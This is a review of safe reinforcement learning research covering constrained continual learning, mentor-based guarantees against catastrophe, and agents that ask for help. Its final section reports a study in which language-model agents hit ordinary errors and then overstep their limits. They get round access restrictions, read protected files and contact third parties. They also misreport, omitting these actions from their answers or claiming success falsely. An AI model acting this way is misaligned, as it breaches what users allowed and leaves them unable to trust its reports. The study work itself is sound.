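Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots and little forgetting. Its lead over CPO on the cheetah is uncertain, because the standard deviation of its cost between runs (452) was larger than the gap between the two averages. With the front leg missing, CPO's cost was only 39, compared with 359 for Safe EWC. The evidence is clearer on the ant, where Safe EWC had a cost of 312 and every method with a limit had a cost of at least 800. But the limit for those methods was 25 per episode, with no incentive to go lower, while Safe EWC was penalized for every violation, so part of its advantage comes from a stricter target.

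It is also unclear how much EWC contributed. Adding it to PPO left the cheetah's forgetting unchanged at 0.242, and forgetting fell to 0.180 only when the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward as well. They didn't test that subtraction without EWC, so it might have caused most of the drop by itself.

The fixed penalty of 5 worked here, although the same penalty had failed for the ant in Achiam and colleagues' circle task. This may be because it discourages the cheetah from speeding without discouraging it from running. A cheetah at the speed limit gets a reward of about 3.2 per step, and one that runs faster gets its speed minus 5, so speeding increases the reward only above about 8.2 metres per second. Running just below the limit is still well rewarded.

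In another experiment, Coursey and colleagues moved the penalty from the reward to the training loss. The cost rose from 393.1 to 6,422.6, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. However, all the results match those of PPO with ordinary EWC to the last digit, which suggests that the penalty had no effect. A cost that the agent has already incurred is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss doesn't affect how the algorithm changes the weights.

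### The coffee mug

The robot arm was much harder to keep both safe and useful.

| Algorithm | Success rate | Cost | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 | 0.440 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 130,253 | 0.366 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 126,259 | 0.510 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 0.560 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 | 0.025 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | −0.618 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 0.070 |

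Safe EWC succeeded in 14% of attempts, mostly by pushing the button. It succeeded with the tap 3% of the time and never closed the drawer. The low forgetting scores near the bottom of the table mean little, because an arm can't forget a task it never learned.

CPO's cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when that change was repeated, even though the mug and the rule about it had stayed the same. Ray and colleagues had expected a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over between tasks more easily than a reward function. In this test, the arm's way of satisfying the cost function failed to carry over, even though the function itself did. Safe EWC's cost showed no such jumps, which Coursey and colleagues take as a sign that it retained the rule. But it rarely completed a task, so it may simply have stayed away from the mug.

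The button results don't fit well with Coursey and colleagues' explanation that the low success rates come from a conflict between safety and performance. Plain PPO, which ignored the mug, pushed the button every time at a cost of 4,296. Safe EWC pushed it 39% of the time at a cost of 42,172, almost ten times as much. The costs vary widely between runs, but an arm that quickly learns a direct movement may well disturb the mug less than one that moves haltingly around it for two million steps.

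The scale of the numbers probably made things worse. The penalty of 5 now applied to every degree of tilt, so a fallen mug took 450 points off the reward at each step. For the methods with a limit, the researchers kept the value of 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees seemed acceptable, but they had defined the limit as applying to a total over many steps. A tilt of 1 degree throughout a 500-step episode adds up to 500 before discounting. If the algorithms applied the limit to that total, almost any contact with the mug would have kept the Lagrangian fine rising, which could explain why those two agents stopped doing their tasks.

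### What the agents did not have to find out

The study simplifies the problem in several ways, most of which Coursey and colleagues state. The changes are sudden and large, and the agent knows when each one happens. EWC depends on knowing this because it has to save the weights at the end of each task. If a leg wore down gradually, the agent would have no obvious moment to save them, though Coursey and colleagues expect small changes to require less adaptation. The limits on harm are soft, so the study does not address dangers that an agent must avoid every time, such as those in controlling a rocket engine.

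The simulator also supplies the cost. At every step it reports the exact speed of the robot or tilt of the mug, which a person has decided beforehand are what matter. Constrained reinforcement learning gets the missing knowledge from the simulator and that person. Critics object that the designer can get the cost function wrong just as easily as the reward, so the method only moves the problem from one to the other. Ray and colleagues answer that an agent could learn costs from people the same way it learns rewards, and that it helps to keep the rules about what not to do separate from the task. Their answer doesn't help with objects that nobody thought of, such as a sugar bowl next to the mug.

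### Constraints that follow the traffic

In all of Coursey and colleagues' tests, the rule stayed the same while the robot or its task changed. Sometimes the rule needs to change too, since a following distance that is safe on an empty road may be too short in dense traffic. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes LILAC+, a system that adjusts its constraints to present and predicted conditions. Tomashevskiy tested it on a simulated car that merges onto a highway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise change.

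LILAC+ combines three constraints and blocks any action that breaks one of them. The first requires larger gaps when LILAC+ predicts denser traffic. The second becomes stricter when conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. The third divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps and reduces each share when the predicted risk is high. With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, each step may use 0.2, or perhaps 0.1 if heavy traffic lies ahead.

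| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The adaptive constraints removed two thirds of the violations that remained under fixed ones, and the car lost a further 8% of its reward. About 98% of the improvement over the unconstrained car came from having any constraints at all. Stricter fixed constraints might have achieved the same result, but Tomashevskiy didn't try them. The car with adaptive constraints doesn't seem to have been more cautious everywhere, though, since it kept slightly less clearance overall than the one with fixed constraints.

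The test also left out the system's hardest task, which is inferring the current conditions from experience. Instead, LILAC+ read them directly from the simulator. Its safety properties hold only if it infers the conditions correctly, predicts them well and always has a safe action available. The experiment doesn't show how often a car on a real road would meet the first two requirements.

### Speed of adaptation as a limit

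The second constraint is the most original of the three, and *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) develops it separately. On this view, a situation can be unsafe for an agent simply because the agent will not adapt to it in time. For example, an agent that is able to learn to drive safely in dense traffic may still have an accident because the traffic thickens before the agent has learned.

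The method summarises recent driving as a point in an abstract space of conditions and predicts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two points is the predicted change, A. The agent's capacity, K, comes from its own history. The designer looks at the past changes after which the agent kept its violations below a tolerated rate, and sets K near the top of their range. The ratio ρ = A/K then sets the highest risk that the agent may accept in an action:

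threshold = τ₀ − κ · max(0, ρ − 1)

where τ₀ is the normal threshold and κ determines how quickly it tightens. Suppose the agent has coped with changes of up to 2 units and the forecast is for 3, so that ρ is 1.5. With τ₀ = 0.4 and κ = 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.3. A shield replaces any riskier action with a safer one. The agent can also use the same ratio during learning, as a penalty on risky actions.

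Tomashevskiy tested both uses on the merging task, with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of steps with a safety violation.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst stretch of 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

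The shield alone did best on two of the three measures. The full method led only in the first 1,000 steps after a change, and by less than the uncertainty in the figures.

These measures can't show whether the agent recovered from a change, which the method was meant to help it do. The traffic conditions switched about every second step, so the first 1,000 steps after any one change contained roughly 500 others, and the unprotected agent's violation rate was almost the same in the early period as in the late one. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that further changes fall within these periods. Even the slowest switching he tried produced about ten changes per 1,000 steps. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their weights, argues that average scores don't establish adaptation and that researchers should report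 how agents recover after a shift, advice that also applies here.

All the protected agents in the experiment used the ratio, and none used a shield with a constant threshold, so the results don't show whether measuring the speed of adaptation adds anything to ordinary shielding. The results also leave out how well the cars drove, which matters because a car that brakes whenever it is uncertain might have few violations but never merge.

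The idea is still reasonable for changes an agent can predict, such as traffic that builds up before rush hour. It would have done little for the cheetah, because nothing in its recent movements indicates that its back leg is about to disappear. The predicted change would stay small and the threshold at its normal level until the leg was gone.

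## Asking a mentor: what can be proved about avoiding catastrophe

The agents that learned under a limit on harm had to cause some harm before they could reduce it. A simulated cheetah can break its speed limit thousands of times, but some agents must avoid even one serious mistake. Suppose an agent has 100 untried actions, each with an independent 1% chance of permanent ruin. Trying them all brings ruin with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. SafeOpt avoids this problem by working outwards from a setting that people already know to be safe. An agent without such a starting point can ask a mentor, and several theorems give conditions under which that is enough to avoid catastrophe.

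### What low regret allows

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much worse it does than a reference policy. They count it as successful if its average regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Suppose an algorithm makes about √T mistakes. It makes 100 mistakes over 10,000 steps, or 1 per 100 steps, and 1,000 mistakes over a million steps, or 1 per 1,000. Its average improves, but if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of at least one fatal mistake rises from 63% to more than 99.99%.

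*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, action a earns 1 point per step for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while action b leads to a trap where the agent earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't do well in both, whatever algorithm it uses.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove more generally that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. The result holds even though this is a weak standard, which a trapped agent meets once nothing it does makes any difference. The proof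 assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximum reward for ever.

The reason is that an asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying things. Suppose it has pressed a red button 50 times without any benefit. In some possible environment, identical so far, the 51st press brings maximum reward forever. An agent that never pressed the button again would be far from optimal there, so an asymptotically optimal agent must press again. The same argument applies to every course of action and every number of attempts. If a course of action has at least probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the agent survives N attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches zero as N grows. The agent avoids destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation because an agent with normal abilities usually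 has some means of self-destruction. They compare it to a mental hospital keeping pens away from its patients.

The theorem gives no time by which the disaster must happen, so an agent whose riskiest option kills it once in a billion attempts could last a long time. It also doesn't apply to agents that are willing to leave some questions open. One of the three researchers, for example, wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it to find out.

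### Survival as the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make survival itself the objective. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, which includes a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs:

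μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Because the product multiplies the chances of surviving each action, small risks accumulate. Taking 1,000 actions that are each 99.9% safe leaves only a 37% chance of survival.

The agent never observes its payoffs. A driver who gets home safely knows that there was no crash, but not whether the risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply an answer to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues call the necessary assumption local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

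|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left side is the difference in safety, in situation x, between the right answer and an answer taken from x′. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant L. Suppose a mentor has shown a car how to take a bend at 50 km/h, and L is 0.001 per km/h. If the car does the same at 52 km/h, it adds at most 0.002 to the risk of a crash. At 90 km/h the added risk could be as high as 0.04, so the car should ask the mentor again.

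### Why rare questions may not be enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the worst case, then, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof constructs an environment with many small, unrelated dangers. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and the range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is completely safe. The other action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, so the safe action can differ between neighbouring sections without an abrupt jump in risk. With L = 1, the wrong action's risk peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000.

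Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. Each answer settles one section, so at least 9,000 remain unsettled. The agent can only guess in those sections, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

With a million sections, each wrong action would be so close to harmless that the agent would survive more than 60% of the time even if it were always wrong. The proof therefore needs many more sections than questions but many fewer sections than steps. If questions are rare, such a number exists for long enough runs. Knowing L and all the future inputs doesn't help the agent, because it still doesn't know the coin tosses.

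### When a few questions are enough

That proof relies on an environment in which the mentor's policy follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They measure simplicity in two standard ways.

The VC dimension of a class of policies is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for each possible combination of answers. Take the class of policies "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some distance". For one obstacle, either answer is possible. For two obstacles at different distances, such as 10 and 20 metres, no policy in the class brakes for the far one but not for the near one, so the VC dimension is 1.

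The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even on the best learner. The opponent chooses each new situation after seeing the learner's earlier answers, but some policy in the class must fit all the answers the opponent declares correct. For the braking rules this number is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a distance within the range still in doubt and declare the learner wrong.

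The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and partly random inputs. An opponent can't choose exact distances when inputs are partly random, so the theorem covers the braking rules on an ordinary road.

The algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight. Occasionally, at random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of each policy that disagrees with the answer, a technique called Hedge. At each step it draws a policy according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action. The agent then searches its stored answers for a situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds one within a set distance of the current situation, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

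Hedge makes wrong proposals rare, and the distance check limits the harm each one can do. If the set distance is 0.001 and L is 1, 20 wrong actions add at most 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe. For inputs of n numbers, the agent's extra risk over the whole run shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), so the share of steps with a question also approaches zero.

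The designer chooses the distance based on the planned length of the run, so an agent built for a longer mission is stricter from the start. This doesn't mean that an agent becomes safer from one day to the next.

### Environments that the agent changes for good

The 2024 guarantee compares the agent with the mentor on the inputs the agent encountered. If a car turns onto a frozen lake, its driving on the ice is compared with how well the mentor would have driven there, even though the mentor might never have gone onto the lake.

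In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let the agent and the mentor start in the same state and then act separately. The agent now has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. It is never reset, it may be unable to return from some states, and there may be infinitely many states. If the mentor's first step leads to 1 point on every later step and the agent's first step leads to 0, the agent's regret after T steps is T − 1.

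The proof splits regret into two parts. State-based regret is what the mentor would earn in its own states minus what it would earn in the agent's states. Action-based regret is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there. For the car on the lake, being on the ice adds to state-based regret, and driving badly on it adds to action-based regret.

Both parts depend on the earlier result. The agent never observes payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The proof can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving into particular states, and treat a departure from the mentor's course like a catastrophe. If R is the limit on the agent's extra risk over the whole run, total regret is at most (T + 1) · R. With R at 1%, the agent loses at most about 0.01 points per step on average. R shrinks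 as the run gets longer, so average regret approaches zero.

Low average regret is a more meaningful guarantee here, because an agent that falls into a trap early loses reward at nearly every later step. The average can approach zero only if early falls become very unlikely. By itself, low average regret is a weaker guarantee against late falls, since a trap in the last 1% of a run can lose the agent at most 1% of the possible reward.

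### Agents that reason about unseen dangers

Earlier theorems assume a Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to each possible account of the world and updates these probabilities as it learns. Kosoy assumes a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the mentor. Kosoy also assumes that the mentor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

Kosoy's agent regularly draws a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis it has not ruled out implies that the mentor would never take that action. Suppose the agent plans to turn right, and two hypotheses remain: one in which the mentor might turn either way, and one in which the mentor always turns left. The right turn might be a trap, so the agent lets the mentor choose. If the mentor turns right, the agent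 can rule out the second hypothesis.

This agent can learn to do much better than its mentor, who might take the best action only 1% of the time. It also asks the mentor few questions. If it plans about 10,000 steps ahead, the number of questions is proportional to the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. However, the constant of proportionality grows quickly with the number of hypotheses.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for environments that change over time and an infinite list of models of the world. Its agent adds models to a set, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. It asks the mentor when, under a randomly drawn guess about the mentor and the world, the mentor would do clearly better than the agent,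 or when every action has a worst-case reward of zero.

"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that for any event that has never happened, such as a chemical leak, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Nobody has to tell the agent what a leak is. One of its models matches the real world until the first leak and then gives zero reward forever. Until a leak happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the true one, so its probability stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If the agent's level of pessimism, β, is high enough, it takes this model into account, and the worst-case value of causing a leak is zero. The agent then does something else or asks its mentor.

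The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a β of 95% guarantees nothing, because the formula gives 50. To bring the limit down to 1%, β has to be 99.999%. If the agent first watches the mentor until w reaches 50%, a β of 99.95% is enough. The agent also becomes reluctant to cause beneficial events that have no precedent, such as a new cure.

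The theorem doesn't rule out disasters in which the mentor takes the final step. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1 point, and tails, worth half a point. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more often. An observer eventually becomes 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. A very pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to push the observer past 99%, so the mentor must usually make the choice that does. In the same way, an agent could bring a real disaster close, and an unsuspecting mentor could then complete it.

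Cohen and Hutter's agent would need far too much computation to build. Cohen and colleagues describe a similarly idealised agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor and is more likely to ask when it expects to learn more from the answer. The table compares the results that protect against irreversible harm.

| Result | Possible environments | What the mentor has to do | What the agent achieves |
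|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | A finite list, each with finitely many states | Avoid every trap and sometimes take the best action | Nearly the best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | An infinite list | Avoid the catastrophe in question | Eventually at least the mentor's reward, and probably no new kind of catastrophe |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Any with a usable measure of similarity | Follow a fixed policy from a learnable class | Nearly the mentor's chance of survival |
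| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, with permanent changes | The same | Nearly the mentor's reward |

### How good and how constant the mentor is

An agent that matches its mentor also fails as often as the mentor does. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, each of them will probably have caused one within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is available who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent.

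Real helpers are often mediocre. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, compared with about 50% expected from a person no better than the robot. The comparison measured progress on the task, and a clumsy movement isn't necessarily dangerous, so these people might still be reliable at avoiding disasters. But the result is evidence against treating every correction as correct.

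The theorems rely on the mentor to demonstrate actions, which is easier to do safely than approving an agent's proposals. Cohen and Hutter note that a person might never carry out a certain complicated and dangerous sequence of actions, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. For example, a surgeon who would never use a particular technique might still approve a plan that includes it.

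In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor also follows a fixed policy. The distance between two identical inputs is zero, so local generalisation requires the mentor's action for the first to be just as good for the second. Suppose a mentor shows a cleaning robot that it can pass close to a vase, and somebody then waxes the floor. If the robot's input doesn't include the state of the floor, the robot treats the old answer as still relevant and doesn't ask again. The guarantee covers a changing environment only if every important change shows up in the input. Cohen and Hutter's agent can consider models in which the floor has changed without the agent observing it, which is partly why the agent is so hard to compute.

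### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A usable measure of similarity is hard to find. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as alike. Their agent needs exact distances to its stored cases, though it doesn't need to know L or how the measure works. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

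*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, called novices, that had learned one version of a task and then faced a changed version, such as a larger maze or blocks of different colours. In the changed version, an expert program could take control at any step, but using it incurred a penalty. The researchers compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 decision rules in all.

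No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several. One method, Deep SVDD, learns a boundary around the training inputs and treats anything outside it as unfamiliar. In 10 of the 19 environments, it did significantly worse than a confidence score that had the novice ask when it had no clear preference among its actions. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence scores of this kind are often good enough when a change affects how the agent performs more than how things look. A change in looks may not affect performance, since a block in a new colour may be just as easy to stack.

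Better rules do exist. Training a decision rule directly on the changed tasks, with the expert present, improved results substantially in 10 environments. But an agent normally can't train on the unexpected situations it will face.

These results are only indirect evidence about catastrophes. The scoring deducted points for every step under the expert's control, so a novice could score well by accepting a few failures in exchange for using the expert less. The games also restarted after each attempt. A method that is useless for deciding when to ask for help in a maze might still recognise the rare input that could lead to catastrophe, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

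### How much of a person's time it takes

The theorems guarantee that questions become rare eventually, but that may be too late to be useful. In the 2025 result, the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the state. Ignoring constants, the share over a million steps is 3% if n is 1, 53% if n is 10 and 93% if n is 100. With n at 10, it falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. These are upper limits, and an agent might ask less in practice. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use and that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

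Robots that learn when to ask already use much less help than this. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors in 10-minute sessions. The supervisors also had to check the robot's photographs of objects. A fixed rule called for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had covered no new ground for 10. A policy trained on simulated missions asked mainly when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to help.

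| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy did better with fewer interruptions, and people found the work less demanding than when the robot made no requests, probably because they didn't have to watch it constantly. But 10.7 requests in 10 minutes is about 64 an hour, so one person could hardly look after ten such robots. More than a third of the requests led to no useful help.

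A robot that is stuck can usually wait, so it does little harm if a person ignores its request for help. Jiang and colleagues' robot asks less often when a person is unlikely to help, and then carries on by itself. But before an irreversible action, it is safer for an agent to stop if its mentor is unhelpful or absent.

People can also hand over control to an agent gradually. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), an operator stepped in when a robot was about to fail but could still recover. The operator controlled 15–20% of the recorded steps early in training and 0–3% near the end. These figures exclude the time the operator spent supervising every run to decide when to intervene.

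*UniIntervene++* (2026) presents a system that learns when a robot needs help, what kind of help to use and when to return control. Across five real tasks, it succeeded 89.67% of the time on average, with 0.77% human intervention. Most of the help came from other programs. On a task called Ring Transfer, the robot's own policy went from 35.78% of the control to 90.51%, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

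*AutoIntervene* (2026) describes a system that returns control to the robot once its situation and proposed action resemble the demonstrations it learned from. This can also save time, because human operators who choose the moment themselves may keep control longer than necessary. The similarity check is a practical version of the distance check in the theorems, but without their guarantee. All three robot systems learn from failures or near-failures, so none of them shows that an agent would ask for help before its first fatal mistake.

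### Language models that ask or stop

Language-model agents can also learn to ask questions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores them on Ask-F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were worth asking with the share of the necessary questions that it asked. An agent that asks about everything does well on the second and badly on the first. Training a model to improve this score on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about recognising when it lacked information, although the two kinds of programming work are fairly similar. The benchmark rewards finding missing information, including what a goal means, but doesn't single out questions that prevent permanent damage.

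An agent without a mentor may be able to quit the task instead. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told 12 language models to quit when they weren't confident. In ToolEmu, a test that simulates the tools an agent uses, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. This is a large gain for a few lines of instructions, but a better average doesn't rule out a catastrophe in a single task.

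A capable mentor can be expensive or impractical to provide on a large scale, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) mathematically studies an agent that may instead decline to act when an input seems unfamiliar. The bound on the agent's regret grows exponentially with the number of values that describe an input, so it is most informative when that number is small. The approach also needs a safe way to decline, which exists when a model can leave an email unsent but not when a quadrotor is in midair.

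## Language-model agents that meet an ordinary error

A language-model agent that can't finish a task can usually stop and tell the user why. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as a missing file or a dead link. The tasks were harmless and nobody tried to trick the agents, but 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%) contained unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The Cornell University researchers call this behaviour an accidental meltdown.

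While the team was still setting up the study, it asked an agent based on GPT-5.2 for a text file from a researcher's website, but the file wasn't there. The agent searched elsewhere and read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including a well-known AI safety benchmark containing requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the team's account as a result, and the matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

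### Seven faults, each with a control

Jha and colleagues ran the agents in a software container that can imitate faults in the file system or the network. The table's last column shows how often each fault led to a meltdown in the 1,920 runs of the main experiment.

| Fault | What the user asked for | Runs with a meltdown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing file | A short summary of a local file that isn't there | 80.6% |
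| Missing dependency | To run a script that needs software the computer lacks | 10.6% |
| Permission denied | The main point of a file the agent may not read | 80.0% |
| Protected file | One value from a file that requires administrator rights | 89.4% |
| Dead link | An analysis of data at an address that returns "not found" | 69.5% |
| Incomplete page | Details from a web page that arrives without them | 14.4% |
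| Rate limit | An analysis of data on a server that refuses further requests | 91.7% |

Every fault had a control, in which the agent received the same task without the fault. For the dead links, the researchers copied the personal websites of ten randomly chosen authors from a machine-learning conference into the container, so that the agents wouldn't burden the real sites. The agents could still access the rest of the internet. They also had an email tool that only simulated sending messages.

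The main experiment used four agent systems, which give a language model its tools and carry out its commands: OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, the HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. GPT-5 ran in all four and accounted for almost half the runs. Five other OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, ran in two of the systems, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 ran only in Magentic-One. The other 80 runs were a pilot study of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers repeated every request several times in two or three wordings, and the choice of wording made little difference to the results.

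### Sorting and grading the behaviour

Language models first listed possibly unsafe actions in the GPT-5 runs. Experts then merged, split and defined groups of these actions over several rounds, producing a classification of 13 behaviours in five categories. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's counts for GPT-5.

| Category | What it covers | Share of GPT-5's medium- and high-severity behaviours |
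|---|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searching, reading or revealing far more than the task needs | 31% |
| Boundary subversion | Weakening or getting round a security restriction, or advising the user to weaken one | 28% |
| Unauthorised outreach | Contacting a third party, or preparing to | 17% |
| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Trying to read protected information, or revealing private content | 14% |
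| Misleading reporting | False or unsupported claims about what the agent found or did | 10% |

A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then applied the classification. For each behaviour, it recorded whether the agent had planned it, attempted it or carried it out, and whether the agent told the user about it in its final answer. It also graded each behaviour's severity as low, medium or high. Low meant a narrow action with negligible risk, and high meant substantial consequences for privacy, security or safety. Medium covered everything in between and could include a plan or an attempt that failed. A run counted as a meltdown if it contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity.

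### What the agents did

Meltdowns occurred with every fault and in every combination of model and agent system. Affected runs had an average of two unsafe behaviours each. Agents attempted most of the unsafe behaviours they planned. With GPT-5, they attempted 74–98% of them, depending on the agent system, and 58–85% of the attempts succeeded.

The agents' final answers left out about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. They left out 41% even of the behaviours that the agents had carried out, so failed plans don't explain the omissions. GPT-5 disclosed 74% of what it carried out, but the newer GPT-5.4 disclosed only 44%. In one run, an agent looking for a dataset retrieved an ordinary web page instead, treated the page's code as the data, and reported the meaningless results as a successful analysis. A user who reads only the final answer can't notice such a mistake.

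More reasoning didn't help GPT-5, which had meltdowns at every level of effort that Jha and colleagues tested. Some behaviours, including using elevated privileges and circumventing access limits, generally became more common as effort increased. Five of the 13 behaviours also became steadily more common from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These five all involve searching widely or getting past an obstacle, which more capable models do better. The researchers had few runs for each of these models, so they treat the trend as only an indication.

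The same model behaved differently in different agent systems. With GPT-5, HAL accounted for more than half of the outreach to third parties, and Codex accounted for 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims. The software around a model therefore affects how the model reacts to an error, and developers can change that software without retraining.

### Does exploration drive the harm?

The error-free runs are the best evidence that the errors triggered the unsafe behaviour. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grader found two unsafe behaviours of low severity, one of medium and none of high. That is 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 per 1,000 in the runs with errors.

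Jha and colleagues also compared the number of steps in each run with the average for the same task and agent system without an error. Errors made the runs two to three times as long, and runs with a meltdown were significantly longer than those with an error but no meltdown. Longer runs have more opportunities for harm, but the rate of harm per step was also about 160 times as high, so length can't fully explain the harm. The agents also took different kinds of steps after an error.

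The link between exploration and harm is only a correlation, and part of it follows from the definitions. Searching far beyond the task counts as unsafe, so an agent that searches widely has both a longer run and a higher chance of a meltdown. Codex fits the pattern only partly. With the four faults on the local computer, its runs with a meltdown were on average much longer than its error-free runs. With a dead link or a rate limit, they were shorter, and the most common problem was a false or unsupported claim. In those cases, Codex seems to have explored too little before making claims.

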